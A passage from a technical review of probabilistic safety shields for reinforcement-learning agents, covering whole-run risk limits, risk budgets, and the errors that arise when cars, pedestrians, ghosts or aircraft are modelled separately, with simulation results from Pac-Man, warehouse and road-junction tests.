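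Which actions the shield allows depends on the order of runs in the log. In the coin-toss example, if a run through the left room comes first, the fatal action there uses up the whole limit, and the shield must block that action in the right room from then on. An unimportant risk early in the log can therefore prevent the shield from allowing a more useful one later.

The method also works online, without an existing log. The shield then blocks a risky choice the first time the policy proposes it and may allow it from the next run on. This delay is essential. Suppose the program updated the shield during the run. If the toss led to the left room, the program would check the fatal action there, find that the limit still held, and allow it immediately. It would do the same in the right room if the toss led there. The agent would therefore reach the bad state every time, even though each of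 the two resulting shields is safe by itself.

These shields remember the whole history because the same action in the same state can be acceptable after one past and not after another. For example, the second shortcut is acceptable after a detour but not after the first shortcut. A shield without memory treats both cases alike, so it must ban one of the shortcuts completely. Heck and colleagues also tested a memoryless version because it needs less data and storage, since one log entry applies to every history that ends in that state.

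### How much the constructed shields allow

The experiments used the slippery corridor, the power-management task and the two drone deliveries, which range from 15 to about 87,000 states. In the power-management task, the agent has to serve as many requests as possible before a battery runs out. Heck and colleagues tested each task with each of three agents, one greedy, one timid and one that picks actions at random, at three values of ν (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the corridor, and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 for the other tasks). Runs lasted 50 steps, and the shields built from logs used a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

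Each of these tasks has a policy that avoids all risk, so the original relative threshold blocked every risky choice whatever the value of δ. The fairer comparison is with the additive version. The table shows some results for the greedy agent. Each pair gives the violation probability, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task | ν | No shield | All-or-nothing | Additive threshold | Built from logs | Built online |
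|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.01 | 0.479 | 0, 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79.2% | 0.010, 79.0% |
| Power management | 0.2 | 0.479 | 0, 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.097, 90.8% | 0.062, 87.0% |
| Corridor | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0, 2.0% | 0.125, 73.5% | 0.125, 96.8% | 0.125, 93.6% |
| Smaller drone task | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0, 20.7% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 65.6% | 0.160, 53.8% |
| Larger drone task | 0.01 | 0.912 | 0, 16.0% | 0.000, 16.0% | 0.000, 16.0% | 0.000, 16.0% |
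| Larger drone task | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0, 16.0% | 0.139, 91.5% | 0.200, 74.3% | 0.197, 73.3% |

In the power-management task, the additive threshold allowed everything the greedy agent did because no single choice looked risky enough to block. The resulting violation probability was 0.479, almost 48 times the strictest limit. Across all 36 combinations of task, agent and limit, the additive threshold failed to meet the limit in 12, while the constructed shields met it in all 36, as the proofs guarantee.

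The extra freedom from the constructed shields depends heavily on the limit ν. With ν = 0.2, the shield built from logs allowed 74.3% of the greedy agent's choices in the larger drone task, compared with 16% for the all-or-nothing shield. With ν = 0.01, it allowed no more than the all-or-nothing shield in that task, and only about two percentage points more in power management. People would want limits far below 0.01 for cars or aircraft, and these experiments give little reason to expect much extra freedom at those limits.

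The additive threshold sometimes did better. In the larger drone task with ν = 0.2, it met the limit and allowed 91.5% of the choices. Nothing guaranteed this in advance, but a designer who can measure the finished policy's risk in the model might reasonably prefer this simpler shield where it works.

Memory helped in some tasks and hurt in others. With ν = 0.2, the shield with memory allowed 65.6% of the greedy agent's choices in the smaller drone task, compared with 23.9% for the memoryless shield. In power management, the memoryless shield allowed slightly more, 92.4% against 90.8%. For the random agent in the smaller drone task, the memoryless shield allowed 81.2% of choices, while the shield with memory allowed 72.2%, no more than the all-or-nothing shield. A random agent seldom repeats a long history exactly, which probably explains why even a million logged steps helped so little.

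The optimistic and pessimistic shields did poorly. With the optimistic shield, the greedy agent in the power management task had a violation probability of about 0.165, against a limit of 0.01. In every task, the pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly the same choices as the all-or-nothing shield.

The shields needed modest computing resources. On one processor core, the simulator handled 2,200 to 2,900 actions a second with an all-or-nothing shield, 1,600 to 2,300 with the shield built from logs, and 700 to 1,800 with the online shield. The constructed shields with memory needed 40 to 432 megabytes, while the simpler shields needed less than 14. Long runs are more of a problem because every history gets longer. In the smaller drone task, the online shield slowed from 2,200 actions a second with 10-step runs to 300 with 200-step runs.

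### Carrying a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues took a different route to a whole-run guarantee in 2025. They add one number to the state, the remaining risk budget, which is the highest violation probability the agent may still have from this point on. The budget starts at ν. Whenever the agent picks an action, it also assigns a budget to every state that might come next, and the shield enforces two conditions:

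1. The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probability of each next state, must not exceed the current budget.
2. No state's budget may be lower than the lowest violation probability achievable from that state.

A bad state always has a budget of 1, so any chance of reaching one uses up budget immediately.

In the three-stage example, the drone starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first shortcut, the 10% chance of a crash uses 0.1. The remaining 0.1 has to cover the 90% of cases in which the drone survives, so the budget at the second stage is 0.1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.111. The second shortcut needs 0.19, so the drone can't always take it, but it can take it at random about 12% of the time and the detour otherwise, which brings the risk of the whole run to 20%. If the drone takes the detour first, it reaches the second stage with the full 0.2 and can take the shortcut. The budget is therefore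 the only information about the past that the shield has to store.

The safety proof is by induction on the number of steps. Within zero steps, an agent that isn't already in a bad state has no chance of a violation, which is within its budget. Suppose that from any state, the chance of a violation within n steps is at most that state's budget. The chance within n + 1 steps is the weighted average of the n-step chances from the possible next states. Each of these is at most that state's budget, and by the first condition the weighted average of those budgets is at most the current budget. The chance of a violation over any number of steps is therefore at most the starting budget, ν. The second condition ensures that the agent can always continue without breaking the rules.

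Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also proved that if the lowest achievable violation probabilities are known exactly, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best of all policies within the limit. If they are approximated, its reward comes arbitrarily close to that level as the approximations improve, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below ν.

This is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the agent now supplies information that an ordinary policy doesn't. In the coin-toss example, it has to divide its budget of 0.5 between the rooms before the toss. It can assign 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. Any of the safe policies is possible, but the agent has to commit to one. A policy trained without budgets can't use the shield as it stands, because it chooses only actions.

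The tests covered six small environments with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest was a Pac-Man game with one ghost, for which the shield's model had over 100,000 states even without the coins. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their shield with unshielded training and with two standard methods, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which train the agent to keep a safety cost low. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training and testing in every environment. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded agent, but much more slowly in two tasks where the direct route led past lava, because it had to find a safer way round.

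PPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned to stay within the limits but failed to reach a good reward in any environment. Such tight limits suit the shield, so the team also ran tests with a limit of 0.5. CPO then found the best policy in two simple environments, though it took much longer than the shielded agent, while PPO-Lagrangian still failed.

### A known and correct model

All of these proofs apply to a finite model whose probabilities the designer knows. Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of the MDP. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2025) need only the part that affects safety, but their model of that part must be correct.

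In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues relaxed this assumption by combining risk budgets with the cautious probability ranges from the previous section. They proved that every policy the shield allows stays within ν, as long as all the true probabilities lie inside their ranges. This condition is hard to ensure in a large model. With 10,000 possible transitions, being 95% sure that every range is right takes about 99.9995% confidence in each one.

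Data alone also can't prove that a transition never happens. The team therefore assumes either that the designer knows which transitions are possible, or that every possible transition has a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, and the low ends of the probability ranges for an action's observed outcomes add up to more than 99%, the action can't have an outcome nobody has seen.

The proofs apply only to a single model that contains everything that could cause a violation. If a designer enforces ν in a separate model for each car and pedestrian, the guarantee holds for each model but not for the whole trip.

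## What follows from treating participants separately

The proofs in the previous section need a joint model that contains the shielded agent and all participants. Such a model grows quickly as participants are added. In the left-turn grid from *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, the shielded car alone has 204 states. Each additional car multiplies the total by 793, and each pedestrian multiplies it by 145.

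| Participants | States in the joint model | Memory for the table |
|---|---|---|
| One car | 162,000 | 5 megabytes |
| One car, one pedestrian | 23 million | 750 megabytes |
| Two cars, one pedestrian | 19 billion | 600 gigabytes |
| Two cars, two pedestrians | 2.7 trillion | 86 terabytes |

The memory figures assume four actions per state and eight bytes per probability. Value iteration updates every entry in every round, so computing time grows too.

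Modeling each participant separately avoids multiplying their state counts together. One model pairs the shielded car with another car, and a second pairs it with a pedestrian. Together, the two models have about 191,000 states. The same two lookup tables work for any number of cars and pedestrians, so a busier street requires more lookups but no more memory.

More detailed grids reach the limit sooner. The planner in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (Schratter, Bouton and colleagues, 2019) can also move the car sideways within its lane, and its model lets the pedestrian face in seven directions. That model has 1.5 million states with one pedestrian and would have almost 16 billion with two. Jansen and colleagues had about 10<sup>12</sup> states in a Pac-Man maze, even without the dots, so they replaced that model with many smaller ones of about a million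 states each. Their largest maze, with four ghosts, required about 269,000 separate computations, which took five and a half hours on a single thread. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their whole-run guarantee on a Pac-Man model with only one ghost, which was smaller than the model of the left turn with one other car.

### Three rules for combining the results

Separate models produce one safety probability per participant for each action, and the shield has to turn these into a single decision. For example, accelerating might have safety probabilities of 0.995, 0.99 and 0.98 with respect to three different participants.

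Jansen and colleagues use the inclusion-exclusion principle to combine the participants' violation probabilities. For two participants with violation probabilities v<sub>1</sub> and v<sub>2</sub>, the chance of hitting at least one is v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub> minus the chance of hitting both. If the collisions are independent, the chance of hitting both is v<sub>1</sub> × v<sub>2</sub>, and the overall safety probability is the product of the individual ones. In the example, this is 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ 0.965. They state as an observation, without caveat, that crashing with one adversary is independent of crashing with the others. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) uses the same product for a robot among obstacles but lists independence as an assumption.

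*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* takes the intersection of the allowed sets, so an action must pass the threshold in every separate model. With λ = 0.97, accelerating passes in all three. The paper uses this rule because the joint model is much larger and would take more computation. According to the paper, the rule is suboptimal because it ignores how the other car and the pedestrian affect each other.

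The scene-decomposition method of Bouton and colleagues uses the minimum of the participants' safety probabilities, here 0.98. The most dangerous participant therefore determines the result, and distant participants don't affect it because their safety probabilities are high. Bouton and colleagues warn that the minimum could be too conservative in crowds.

If every model uses the same absolute threshold λ, the intersection and the minimum allow the same actions, because the lowest probability is above λ only when all of them are. The product is stricter and blocks accelerating at λ = 0.97, which the other two rules allow.

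A relative threshold always allows the safest action within one participant's model, but the actions allowed for different participants may not overlap. For example, if waiting is the only zero-risk action with respect to one participant and driving on is the only one with respect to another, no action is allowed for both. To guarantee that some action passes, a designer has to combine the probabilities across participants before applying the threshold δ.

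### Each model assumes a different plan

A separate model of one participant gives a safety probability that assumes the agent will afterwards act in the best way towards that participant. Bouton, Julian and colleagues (2018), in *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning*, say that combined results fall short of the best solution because each subproblem is solved as if the agent would follow that subproblem's policy whatever the other participants do.

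We can derive the direction of the resulting error by assuming that each participant reacts only to the shielded agent and makes its random choices independently of the others, and then considering the policy that is safest with respect to all participants.

1. Every run that avoids all participants also avoids participant i. Under this policy, the chance of avoiding everyone is therefore at most the chance of avoiding i.
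2. The separate model for i allows for this policy too. From i's point of view, the agent's reactions to other participants are just random variation, which can't make the agent better at avoiding i. The chance of avoiding i is therefore at most the separate safety probability P<sub>i</sub>(s, a).
3. This is true for every participant, so the joint safety probability is at most the smallest of the separate ones.

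Under these assumptions, the minimum rule either gives the exact probability of safety or overstates it. The error can be as large as 1. For example, suppose a car is driving down a narrow street while a pedestrian steps towards a crossing ahead and a lorry with failed brakes closes in from behind. The car can turn into a side street now or hold its speed for one more step. If it holds its speed, it must then brake to avoid the pedestrian but accelerate to avoid the lorry.

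| Holding speed now | Best next action | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the pedestrian | Brake | 1 |
| Model with the lorry | Accelerate | 1 |
| Joint model | None helps | 0 |

The minimum and the product are both 1, and the intersection allows the action at any threshold below 1, so all three rules let the car drive past the side street, which was its only way out. One step later the danger appears in the tables, since braking has a value of 0 with respect to the lorry and accelerating has a value of 0 with respect to the pedestrian, but by then no action is safe. Pac-Man has the same problem in a corridor with a ghost at each end.

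Aircraft get into this situation more easily than cars because they can't stop. *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications* (Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues, 2019) describes a case with three drones. Two of them approach the third head-on, one slightly to its left and one slightly to its right. The rule for one pair requires the third drone to turn right, and the rule for the other pair requires it to turn left, so it can satisfy either rule alone but not both.

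Their solution is to use one evasive manoeuvre, such as everybody turning the same way, for every pair. A group of 20 aircraft has 190 pairs, and a situation counts as safe only if the manoeuvre keeps all 190 apart. This rules out some situations that the aircraft could have escaped with a better combination of turns. But all the pairwise calculations assume the same plan, unlike the separate models of the car, the pedestrian and the lorry.

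Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, found a similar failure with simulated air taxis. Two taxis, each with a safety filter that corrected dangerous commands, passed each other safely. When a third was added, the taxis came closer than the required distance, even though all three tried to keep apart and each pair started where it could have avoided a collision on its own. Control engineers call such a starting position a leaky corner. According to Choi and colleagues, there is no known general way to find leaky corners without analysing all the constraints together, which is the calculation that separate models are supposed to avoid.

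Both aircraft examples use methods that label a situation safe or unsafe, without probabilities. They correspond to the extreme case in which the probability of staying safe is 1 for each participant separately and 0 for all of them together. The gap is usually smaller when the participants' behavior is uncertain, and it disappears when one plan is the safest with respect to every participant, as when braking is the right response to each of five pedestrians on the same crossing.

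One remedy is to learn a correction to the combined values. Bouton and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to do this for a car approaching a crossing with up to ten pedestrians. Among policies that had no collisions in 1,000 simulations, adding the correction to the minimum rule reduced the average crossing time from 9.65 to 8.38 seconds. The pedestrians ignored the car and one another, so interaction can't explain the improvement. Some of it may come from repairing ordinary training errors, such as braking after the crossing. The correction has no guarantee, so a shield that relied on it would lose any guarantee proved for the original tables.

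### Why collisions aren't independent

The product rule has another problem, even when the agent's plan is fixed. Every collision involves the same shielded agent, so whatever moves the agent towards one participant also moves it towards or away from the others.

For example, a car on an icy bend might have a 10% chance of skidding left and a 10% chance of skidding right, and a skid always hits anyone on that side. Two pedestrians are standing still and don't influence each other. The chance of hitting somebody is 20% if one stands on each side, but 10% if both stand on the left. Each pedestrian has a 10% risk in both cases, so the product rule gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% in both.

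When the plan is fixed, this mistake is seldom dangerous. The true risk can't exceed the sum of the separate risks, and the product rule comes close to that sum when the risks are small. The product rule can understate the true risk by at most half the square of the sum, which is 2 percentage points if the risks add up to 20% and 0.005 points if they add up to 1%. It can overstate the risk by much more. If ten people wait at one bus stop beside the icy road and each has a 1% risk from the same skid, the true risk of hitting anyone is 1%, but the product rule gives 9.6%.

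Treating collisions as independent is therefore mostly a source of excess caution. The serious underestimates come from multiplying probabilities that belong to different plans.

### Participants who react to one another

Real road users also respond to each other, so the assumption behind the argument about the minimum does not hold. The joint safety probability can then be higher or lower than the smallest of the probabilities computed for each participant separately.

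A shield that models each participant separately can be too cautious when one participant yields to another. Suppose the shielded car is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, and a pedestrian has just stepped onto the crossing in front of that car. The oncoming car will stop, which leaves time for the turn. But the separate model of the oncoming car doesn't include the pedestrian, so it predicts that the car will drive straight on, and the shield blocks the turn. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* calls the intersection rule suboptimal because it misses this kind of opportunity.

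Separate models are too lax when one car swerves around another. Suppose a van has stopped in the oncoming lane, and the car behind it is about to pull out into the shielded car's lane. The model with the van contains only a stationary vehicle in another lane, which is harmless. The model with the moving car leaves out the van, so the driver has no reason to change lanes. Both models assign a high safety probability to continuing ahead because neither includes the possible head-on collision.

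Learning the separate models from real traffic doesn't solve this. Suppose drivers pull out 30% of the time when a van blocks their lane and never otherwise, and a van is there 2% of the time. A model without the van learns the average, 0.6%, which is too high when the lane is clear and 50 times too low when it is blocked. If pulling out always causes a crash, a shield with λ = 0.99 allows the shielded car to drive on even when a van is there.

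Jansen and colleagues' behaviour models each leave out the other ghosts, so they can't represent cooperation between ghosts. If two ghosts cooperated to block both ends of a corridor, the separate models would represent their positions as a coincidence.

The two kinds of error don't usefully cancel out, because excess caution wastes time at junctions where people yield, while failing to anticipate a swerve causes a crash somewhere else. A designer who knows only that participants interact can't tell which error the shield will make in a given scene, or correct for it by moving the threshold.

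### Adding up the risks

Even if the participants don't interact and the agent follows one plan, a risk threshold for each participant doesn't keep the total risk below that threshold. If each of ten participants has a 1% chance of a collision with the agent, the chance of at least one collision is 9.6% if the collisions are independent, and at most 10% if they aren't.

The 10% comes from the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent.

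| Participants at 1% each | Risk if independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 100% |

The bound overestimates the risk only slightly when the total is small. *FPR* (2018), which covers a fast method for computing collision risks along a path, makes this point for robots among uncertain obstacles. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) notes that the bound is exact if the agent can hit only one obstacle per run, as in the example with pedestrians on opposite sides of the icy bend.

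However, the separate risks must all be for the same policy. *Reconnaissance and Planning algorithm for constrained MDP* (2019) includes this condition in its theorem, which bounds a policy's collision probability by the sum of that same policy's collision probabilities with each obstacle. But a shield's tables usually contain the lowest achievable risk with respect to each participant, and each of these minimums may require a different policy. In the lorry example, both minimums are 0, so their sum is 0, but the true risk is 1.

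A designer can get valid figures by fixing what happens after the current action, for instance "brake to a stop and stay there". Each separate model then computes the risk of taking the action and braking afterwards. If the participants don't react to one another, the sum of these risks is an upper limit on the risk of that plan, and the best joint plan is at least as safe. Holding speed in front of the lorry would have a summed risk of 0 + 1 = 1, so the shield would block it. However, the shield would also block any action that is safe only with a more skilful follow-up than braking. Using the learned policy itself as the fixed plan would block fewer safe actions, but a policy that reacts to all participants can't be evaluated in a model that contains only one of them.

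### Dividing the limit among participants

One way to apply the union bound is to divide the overall limit ν among the participants. With ν = 1% and ten participants, equal shares are 0.1% each. The same arithmetic applies to thresholds on single actions. Guaranteeing a joint safety probability of 0.9999 with ten participants requires a probability of 0.99999 in each separate model. The error from the grid then has to be below 0.00001, ten times smaller than for a single participant.

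Equal shares are inefficient. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (2017) points out that they reserve as much risk for an irrelevant object far away as for one right beside the path. If nine of the ten participants are so distant that 0.001% is enough for each, 0.991% remains for the one nearby, almost ten times its equal share. But the shares must add up to at most ν over the whole run. A shield that gave most of the limit to the nearest participant, and did so again whenever another came closer, would allocate the limit several times over.

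Dividing the limit into shares also requires a list of participants. Nobody knows in advance how many people a car will meet on a trip through a city, so the designer has to hold back part of the limit or apply it to a shorter period, such as the time spent crossing one junction.

If the separate risks are estimated from data, their uncertainty adds up too. *Formal Estimation of Collision Risks for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) adds up the individual risk limits to get one for the whole system, and adds up the chances that each limit is wrong. Ten limits that each hold with 99% confidence give a total that holds with at least 90% confidence.

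Dividing ν doesn't remove the conflict between plans. A designer could give each participant its own risk budget, like the one Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, and update it in that participant's separate model. Their proof relies on the agent always being able to continue within its budget. In front of the lorry, both budgets can be zero and every check can still pass while the car holds its speed, but at the next step braking would exceed one budget and accelerating would exceed the other.

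### When no action passes

The set of allowed actions shrinks as participants are added. Each new participant can rule out actions that were previously allowed, and if the designer divides the limit among participants, each one's threshold also becomes stricter.

A rough calculation shows how fast the first effect can grow. Suppose each participant independently blocks each of the car's four actions with a probability of 10%. The chance that no action is left is then 3% with five participants, 18% with ten and 60% with twenty. The numbers would differ in traffic, because one action is often safe with respect to many participants at once, and braking is safe more often than accelerating.

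*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) reports that when each agent enforces a constraint for every neighbour, constraints are likewise more likely to conflict as the number of agents grows. Its filter is tuned on encounters between two agents, and the paper assumes that the resulting constraints can be combined in most cases.

Dividing the risk limit among participants can rule out every action even when their constraints don't conflict. If a car driving past a busy pavement poses an unavoidable 0.05% risk to each pedestrian, and these risks add up, then 20 pedestrians use up a 1% limit. With a 21st, the shield blocks every action, although the car is doing nothing unusual.

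The shield then depends on its fallback action. In the left-turn study, this action is hard braking, which the paper describes as always safe in that scenario. That is plausible for a car approaching a junction at low speed, but braking hard in front of the lorry is unsafe. An air taxi cannot brake to a stop at all, because in Choi and colleagues' model it must fly at 60 knots or more.

The minimum rule instead scores each action by its lowest probability of safety for any one participant, and picks the action with the highest score. This ignores how many participants are in danger. Suppose swerving has a 10% chance of hitting one person and no chance of hitting anyone else, while braking has a 5% chance of hitting each of ten people. The minimum is 0.90 for swerving and 0.95 for braking, so the shield brakes. If the ten risks are independent, braking has about a 40% chance of hitting at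 least one person, compared with 10% for swerving.

Other designs compromise. *Collaborative Safety-Critical Formation Control with Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) describes an agent whose own safe actions include some that suit one neighbour and some that suit another, but none that suits both. Its algorithm picks the safe action closest to what both neighbours need. Choi and colleagues' filter responds only to the neighbour with whom a collision is most urgent. Both methods are reasonable when no action is fully acceptable, but neither restores the guarantee that existed before the conflict.

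### When separate models are good enough

The case for separate models is that participants in most scenes interact less than in these examples. Most participants are too far away to matter, and the designer can model the few that do interact as a small group.

Ignoring a distant participant, such as a ghost in Pac-Man, is exact as long as it can neither reach the player within the horizon nor affect how nearer ghosts behave during that time. On a road, the second condition can fail at long range, since a fire engine two streets away can make the car in front pull over. The argument also covers only the horizon, and steering away from one ghost now may lead the player towards another that was out of range.

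Choi and colleagues proved a condition under which it is enough to consider aircraft in pairs. They define a conflict range, beyond which an aircraft can keep clear of another whatever the other does. If at most one neighbour is within this range, and that pair can still avoid a collision by cooperating, the two can concentrate on each other while the others stay away. The range is 4,600 feet for the air taxis, with a required separation of 2,200 feet, and 1 metre for small drones, with a required separation of half a metre. The aircraft must also be able to detect neighbours beyond the conflict range.

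The condition covers the lorry example, where two participants were too close at the same time. But it assumes that all the other participants actively avoid collisions, which a designer can arrange for a fleet of air taxis but not for pedestrians. It is also defined from only one aircraft's point of view, so two neighbours that both avoid that aircraft may still get in each other's way. Choi and colleagues describe the general problem as open. They train their policy to avoid crowded situations, which makes conflicts rarer but does not rule them out.

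Modelling small groups jointly accounts for interactions within each group. The basic scene in Bouton and colleagues' decomposition method contains the shielded car, one other car, one pedestrian and one obstacle that may block the view. Its safety table has about 23 million states and can represent a car that yields to a pedestrian. For a busier junction, the method looks up every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and uses the lowest value. With one pedestrian and a decision every 0.1 seconds, their program ran in real time with up to seven cars. They suggest that deciding every half second or running the lookups in parallel would allow more. The number of lookups grows with the product of the numbers of cars and pedestrians, so seven cars and seven pedestrians make 49 combinations for each obstacle.

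Taking the minimum over groups can undo the benefit of forming them. Suppose an oncoming car is yielding to Anna, who is on the crossing, while Ben stands on a distant pavement. The turn is safe in the group that pairs the car with Anna, because the car stops. But in the group that pairs it with Ben, the car has nobody to yield to and drives on. The minimum is the second result, so the shield blocks the turn, as it would have with separate models. Bouton and colleagues also add an absent car and an absent pedestrian to allow for people hidden from view, and the absent pedestrian can have the same effect as Ben even when Anna is the only person there. This may be partly why the minimum can be too conservative in crowds, although when participants ignore each other, it can only overstate safety. Each group also contains only one other car, so it still can't represent a car that swerves around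 a van.

A better division would group together only participants who affect each other. This works as long as the groups stay small. On the left-turn grid, one car and one pedestrian are easily manageable, but a second car increases the table to 600 gigabytes. Even perfect grouping would leave the conflict between plans unresolved, because the pedestrian and the lorry didn't affect each other and would still be treated separately. Separate results are exact if the groups don't affect one another and the shielded agent can follow one plan that is safest for every group, for example because it meets them one after another with enough room in between. Quiet junctions often meet both conditions, but busy crossings, merging lanes and crowded corridors often don't, and there the joint model is too large to check how big the error is.

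## Simulations of one shielded agent among several others

When the joint model is too large to compute, a designer can still run the shield in a simulation that includes every agent and count the accidents. The first tests of this kind simulated a video game, a warehouse and a road junction. Their results ranged from no collisions to a shielded agent that rarely survived.

### Pac-Man with one to four ghosts

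Jansen and colleagues trained a Pac-Man player for 300 games in each of four mazes, with and without a shield. The player earned 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It lost 1 point for each step and 500 if a ghost caught it, which also ended the game. The learned policy reacted only to the distance to the nearest dot, whether a ghost was one step away, and whether a collision was imminent.

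The dots in the classic maze don't affect safety, and leaving them out reduces the model from about 10<sup>50</sup> states to about 10<sup>12</sup>. The shield looks only ten steps ahead and treats each ghost separately.

| Maze | Ghosts | Computations | Time (seconds) | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
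| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

Computing time rose 34-fold from the smallest maze to the largest, but only because there were more computations. Each took between 0.07 and 0.18 seconds on average, with no upward trend as the number of ghosts grew. In a joint model, every extra ghost would have multiplied the number of states.

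The shield's protection got much worse, though. With four ghosts, the win rate rounded to zero, which means the player won at most one of 300 games. The shield still raised the player's score by delaying capture. Nearly every game ended with the loss of 500 points, so an average score of 339.9 means the player had earned about 840 points before a ghost caught it, and must have eaten about 84 dots or more. Without the shield, the same calculation gives at least 37 dots.

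Jansen and colleagues attribute the losses with three or four ghosts to the shield's ten-step horizon, which they say is too short to keep the player from being encircled before it can finish the game. The table alone can't confirm this, because the mazes with more ghosts are also larger and take longer to clear. The effect of size can be roughly estimated from the smallest maze, which has 63 squares and where the player won 84% of games. If the player had the same chance of surviving every 63 squares in the three larger mazes, it would win about 75%, 62% and 15% of games there. It actually won 40%, 7% and 0%, so the extra ghosts probably caused much of the decline.

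Separate models of each ghost also fail when the ghosts encircle the player, because any single ghost leaves the player a way out. A joint model with the same ten-step horizon would detect a closing trap up to ten steps ahead, while separate models may miss it until the last moment. The short horizon and the use of separate models could therefore both have contributed, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between their effects.

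In the smallest maze, the player lost 16% of its games against a single ghost. With one ghost, the separate and joint models are the same, so neither the number of ghosts nor modelling them separately can explain these losses. Possible causes are the horizon, errors in the learned model of the ghost, and the shield's rule of allowing riskier actions when the player stops making progress. The figures also cover the whole training period, including early games before the player had learned anything, so a fully trained policy might do better.

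### Forklift trucks in a warehouse

In the warehouse test, a forklift truck collects packages from shelves and takes them to the exit while other trucks do the same. Some corridors are too narrow for two trucks to pass each other, and the area around the exit gets crowded. The truck earns 20 points for loading a package, 20 for delivering it and 500 for completing the job. It loses a point per step and 500 points for a collision, which ends the run.

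Jansen and colleagues varied how much of the warehouse the shield covered. It restricted the truck's actions only at the two, four or eight crossings nearest the exit.

| Crossings with a shield | Average score | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding a few critical places evidently achieves a lot, and it saves computation. But with eight crossings shielded, 29% of runs still ended in a collision, and extending the shield further had very little effect. The remaining collisions therefore had some cause other than gaps in coverage, possibly the ten-step horizon, the behaviour models or conflicts between trucks, but the results don't show which.

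### A left turn past one car and one pedestrian

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* tested the left turn with a pedestrian, with another car, and with both. When both were present, the shield combined two separate tables by the intersection rule. The results come from 10,000 simulations. Each cell gives the collision rate, then the average number of time steps to complete the turn.

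| Policy | One pedestrian | One car | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.05%, 41.8 | 2.18%, 26.6 | 3.62%, 42.1 |
| Learned, no shield | 0.63%, 22.7 | 0.20%, 14.8 | 0.96%, 22.2 |
| Learned, with shield | 0%, 17.2 | 0%, 22.4 | 0%, 28.5 |
| Random, with shield | 0%, 77.1 | 0%, 76.3 | 0%, 87.3 |

The last row is the hardest test of the shield because that agent chose randomly among the allowed actions and did nothing itself to avoid collisions. It still had no collisions, and neither did the shielded learner during training.

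With both participants present, the shielded car took 28% longer than the unshielded one. The researchers also tried replacing the shield with a collision penalty of 1 to 5 points, against a reward of 1 for completing the turn. No penalty gave a policy as safe as the shielded one at a comparable speed, and at 5 points the car never left its starting position.

Zero collisions in 10,000 runs is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a collision risk of 0.03%, three times the most that a threshold of 0.9999 is meant to allow. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of seeing no collision is (1 − p)<sup>10,000</sup>, which is 37% for a rate of 0.01% and 5% for a rate of 0.03%. It would take about 30,000 runs without a collision to rule out everything above 0.01% at the same confidence level. The paper cautions that collisions may occur in a longer test.

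The random agent's runs narrow this down a little. If each policy had its own 10,000 runs, as the precision of the published rates suggests, the two shielded policies together made 20,000 turns past a car and a pedestrian without a collision, so their average collision rate is probably below 0.015%.

Whatever the exact rate, this junction was very unlikely to expose the dangerous errors of separate models. Hard braking is always safe there, so the car never faces one participant that requires it to brake and another that requires it to accelerate. The other car reacts to the pedestrian only by yielding, and a shield that doesn't predict this mostly makes its car wait longer than necessary. No participant in the simulation swerves around an obstacle into the shielded car's lane. Some of the extra crossing time may come from the intersection rule, but measuring that would have required a joint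 shield for the same junction.

In other respects the simulated junction was harsher than a real one. The hand-written policy, which resembles the one that drives the other car, crashed on about one turn in 28. The collision rates are useful for comparing policies, but they are a poor guide to how often any of them would crash on a road.

### A busier junction

Bouton and colleagues tested their scene-decomposition method, which takes the minimum over groups of one car and one pedestrian, at a T-junction. The shielded car starts from a standstill in each of five scenarios:

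| Scenario | Other road users | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| a | One car | Inaccurate sensors |
| b | One car | Inaccurate sensors, and an obstacle hides the car at first |
| c | One car and one pedestrian | The other car yields to the pedestrian |
| d | One car turning left | The other car yields only if the shielded car sets off |
| e | A steady flow of both | Inaccurate sensors and roadside obstacles |

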